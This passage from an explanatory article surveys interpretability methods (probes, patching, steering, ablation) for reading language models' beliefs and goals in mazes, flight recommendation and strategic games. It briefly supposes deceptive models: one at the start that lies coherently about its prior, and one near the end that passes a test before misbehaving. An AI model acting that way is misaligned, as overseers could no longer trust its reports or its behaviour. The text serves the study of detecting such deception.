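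Such a model could also lie coherently by reporting a false prior of 20% for the deal, giving its true likelihoods and updating to the 33% that the prior and likelihoods together imply. Researchers would need evidence beyond these numbers to detect the lie, such as whether the model acts as if the deal were unlikely or what its internal activations suggest it believes.

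## Can a model's internal representations settle what its behavior leaves open?

The corridor robot walked away from its charger, and its designers could test explanations only by changing what it faced. If the robot's network contains a map of the corridor, they could also read the map, or edit it and see where the robot goes:

| Test | Wrong goal | False belief | Reversed planner | Indifferent planner |
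|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the map | Charger on the left | Charger on the right | Charger on the left | Charger on the left |
| Move the charger to the other end of the map | Still goes right | Goes left | Goes left | Still goes right |

The designers can identify the robot with the false belief by reading its map, and then the one with the reversed planner by editing the map. But a robot whose goal is to stay away from the charger would give the same results as the one with the reversed planner. The other two robots ignore the charger in both tests, so the designers would still need something like the door with a lever to tell them apart.

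Researchers can apply the same idea to single actions by comparing a model's move with the best move in the real environment and the best move in the environment as the model represents it. If the move is wrong in the real environment but right in the represented one, the error probably comes from a false belief. If it is wrong in both, the model may have planned badly or pursued another goal, or the researchers may have misread its beliefs. This comparison uses the model's beliefs at the moment it acts, whereas goal-directedness scores compare a model with what its separately tested skills predict.

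### Reading a network's activations

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and revises the list at every layer of the network. A *probe*, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains, is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, calculates a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

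The h's are activations, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples where they know the answer. To read the robot's belief about its charger, they would record its activations in many corridors, fit w and b on some of the recordings and test the probe on the rest.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself. For example, a probe that can read the position of every wall could learn to find the shortest path even if the model had not found it.

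To check whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change them and see whether its behavior changes. They can copy in activations from another run (*patching*), shift the activations in a chosen direction (*steering*) or remove part of them (*ablation*).

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to test a probe for whether a statement is true. They told Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to judge statements incorrectly, and split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and then by how strongly the model's answer depended on that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

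Removing features that ranked high for influence on both the probe and the model's answer changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The researchers had selected the first group partly for its influence on the answer, which favored it in this comparison. On statements held back from the selection, the gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% versus 8.5%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output far more than removing the shared ones did, so an intervention can greatly change a probe's output while having little effect on the model's behavior.

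A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A probe's failure to find a belief is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

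### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues compared the moves of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with both the real maze and the maze the model seemed to represent internally. The model received the whole maze as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and chose one step at a time. The researchers avoided mazes with hidden squares, where even GPT-5.1 moved toward known dead ends, because such errors could reflect either a lack of skill or a lack of a goal.

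The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from no inner walls to a full maze, and the shortest paths were computed for each. The model took an optimal step 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always took an optimal step when there were no inner walls, but did so only 66.6% of the time in full mazes. An agent that is trying to reach the goal but has limited skill should show this pattern.

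The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder, and none significantly affected the model's performance. They concluded that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But this test might miss a preference for one corner, like the one the agent trained to find cheese had. If the original mazes were random, such a preference would help in some mazes and hurt in others, both before and after a rotation, so the average performance could stay the same.

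A bias showed more clearly when the researchers added keys. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The effect is small in absolute terms, since only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal.

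In another set of mazes, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Both paths were optimal, so comparing the model's path with an optimal one would not reveal an error, even if the model chose its path because of the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress. That association could act as a minor goal, but it could also produce a false belief. The model was told in its instructions that keys open doors, so it may have assumed it would need one.

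### The map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues next trained probes on activations from just before and just after the model's written reasoning. The probes used a square's coordinates to predict whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network was about 70% accurate, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe was only 39.1% accurate. The decoded maps usually put the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but showed walls poorly.

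A separate probe was trained to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not use its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probe was not solving the maze itself.

| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

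Reasoning seems to replace information about the maze with information about the next step. A poor map decoded after reasoning is weak evidence of a false belief, because the model may have already used the map to choose its move. The probe could barely decode longer plans. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because an agent often takes several steps in the same direction.

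To judge the model by its own beliefs, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each map decoded before reasoning. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures.

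This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentages. About 87% of the model's moves fit the real maze, more than fit the decoded one. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze, so the model must have been using information that the probe missed. Some wrong moves will also look right on a faulty map by chance, because two of the four directions often lead toward the goal on an open grid. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from unrelated mazes would show how much of the 57.9% is chance.

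The explanation also accounts for the smallest share of wrong moves in the full mazes, where the model erred most. Only 37.4% of the wrong moves there were correct according to the decoded map. The rest could come from poor planning, or from walls that the model represented but the probe failed to detect.

Patching also did not show that the decoded map guides the model's moves. The researchers took pairs of mazes that required different moves and copied activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. Patching one layer at a time, including at the points where the probes had read the map, never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did redirect the move, but this replaces too much information to attribute the effect to the map specifically.

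### Beliefs about a traveler

The evidence for a working belief is stronger in Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. Their models recommended flights over five rounds. In each round, a model chose one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The user's weights for departure time, duration, stops and price were hidden but stayed the same, so the model could infer them. An ideal assistant keeps a probability for each possible set of weights and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility:

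expected utility of a flight = Σ P(weights) × (weights · features of the flight)

The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the user's true choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. True choices may be worse training data because some of them cannot be inferred from the evidence. Even the ideal assistant predicted only 81% of them in the last round.

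Linear probes recovered beliefs about the user from both versions, though more accurately from the first. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers patched in a different belief, such as that the user strongly prefers short flights. They scored whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5. The first version scored 0.77 and the second 0.52. Random patches of the same size had almost no effect. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but patching it no longer worked.

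The researchers then gave each model's decoded beliefs to a program that calculates expected utility exactly. The program has the model's beliefs but makes no mistakes in using them, so its score divides the model's shortfall in two:

shortfall = (100% − program's agreement) + (program's agreement − model's agreement)

| Version trained on | Model's agreement | Program's agreement | Shortfall from beliefs | Shortfall from using them |
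|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal recommendations | 84% | 86% | 14 points | 2 points |
| True choices | 69% | 78% | 22 points | 9 points |

The first version's errors therefore come mostly from its beliefs, while the second also fails to use some of what it represents. Patching the first version's beliefs into the second supports this account, since it raised the second's score on the patching test from 0.52 to only 0.61, still well below 0.77. The split is approximate because any information the probe misses counts as a fault in the model's beliefs.

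The results are also less clear for other models. Llama 3.1 showed a similar split, but the program still improved agreement by 7 points for the Qwen 2.5 version trained on ideal recommendations, compared with 6 points for the version trained on true choices. Patching beliefs into Qwen worked barely better than chance. The description "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow" therefore fits Gemma, but not every model trained this way.

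### Beliefs about an opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a larger gap between belief and action in models without such training (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B). In the simplest of the paper's three games, both players choose A or B at the same time, and the opponent plays each letter with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from earlier rounds.

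Linear probes estimated this probability better than the models did when asked. But a probe given only the raw record of the game did nearly as well, because the probability is close to how often the opponent has played each letter. The models' own inference matters more in harder cases, where their beliefs were less accurate. When the opponent was one of two types with different strategies, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type also switched strategies between red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In longer games, the models' beliefs changed too little in response to new evidence.

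To look for errors after the belief has formed, the researchers calculated the best response to it:

expected payoff of an action = Σ P(opponent's action) × payoff

Suppose A scores 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B always scores 5. A model that represents a 60% chance of the opponent playing A should play A, which scores 5.6 points on average. If it plays B, it has failed to act on its belief, whether or not the belief is true.

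Best responses to the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. That figure includes tiny gains, because a model loses a little whenever it gives the worse action any probability. The size of the gains is more informative. Llama's play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining distance.

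Part of the loss came from a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but it gave B much less when B was best. An observer who saw only the moves might have inferred an odd preference among the outcomes. Changing the labels showed that the bias followed the letter, so this behavioral test rules out that explanation without a probe of the model's internal representations.

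Steering a model toward a new belief about the opponent brought its play closer to what that belief called for in about 70% of these games, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, steering gpt-oss-20B did no better than chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play much more, but did not reliably raise their payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues call whatever the probe recovers an internal belief, whether or not the model uses it. Their payoff comparison therefore shows that useful information went unused, but not where in the network the failure occurs.

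The gap is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### From a plan to an objective

In all these studies, the researchers decided which action was best by assuming an objective. Sobotka and colleagues judged actions by the points that the prompt said the players wanted to maximize. A model that also wanted the opponent to score well could have accurate beliefs, plan perfectly and still show a gap between belief and action. A false belief can't be the whole explanation for the gap, but poor planning or a different goal could be.

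The maze probes recovered the position of the square that the instructions marked as the goal, which may not be the agent's own goal. An agent with the objective of avoiding that square would also need to represent its position. A decoded plan may not identify the objective either, because "up, up, right" may lead to both the cheese and the corner.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* comes closer to reading a goal from a model's internal representations. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B multi-step programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose outputs represent the model's next step. Another run of the same model could usually describe that step from these outputs several tokens before the model began it. When the researchers copied the outputs from a Python program into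 a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same step in C++. This suggests that the representation affects the model's behavior and works in different contexts, as we would expect of a goal.

But the model seems to keep rereading this sub-goal from its instructions. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the other prompt's step about 94% of the time. The heads show what the model is about to do, but not why it follows the instructions. A model whose objective is to help the user and one whose objective is to pass a test before misbehaving would both represent "check for palindromes" before writing that check.

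Training a probe to read a network's objective directly would require examples labeled with the correct objective. Researchers know where a maze's walls are and how an opponent chooses its moves, but they don't know what objective a trained network has learned. They could train networks on different rewards and label each network with its reward, but some labels would be wrong, since an agent rewarded for reaching cheese may learn to seek the corner where the cheese was placed during training.

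Editing a representation suspected of being the agent's goal would be a better test. If changing that representation alone sent the agent to a new target in mazes with many different layouts, without changing its map of the maze, the representation would be acting as a goal, at least in those mazes.
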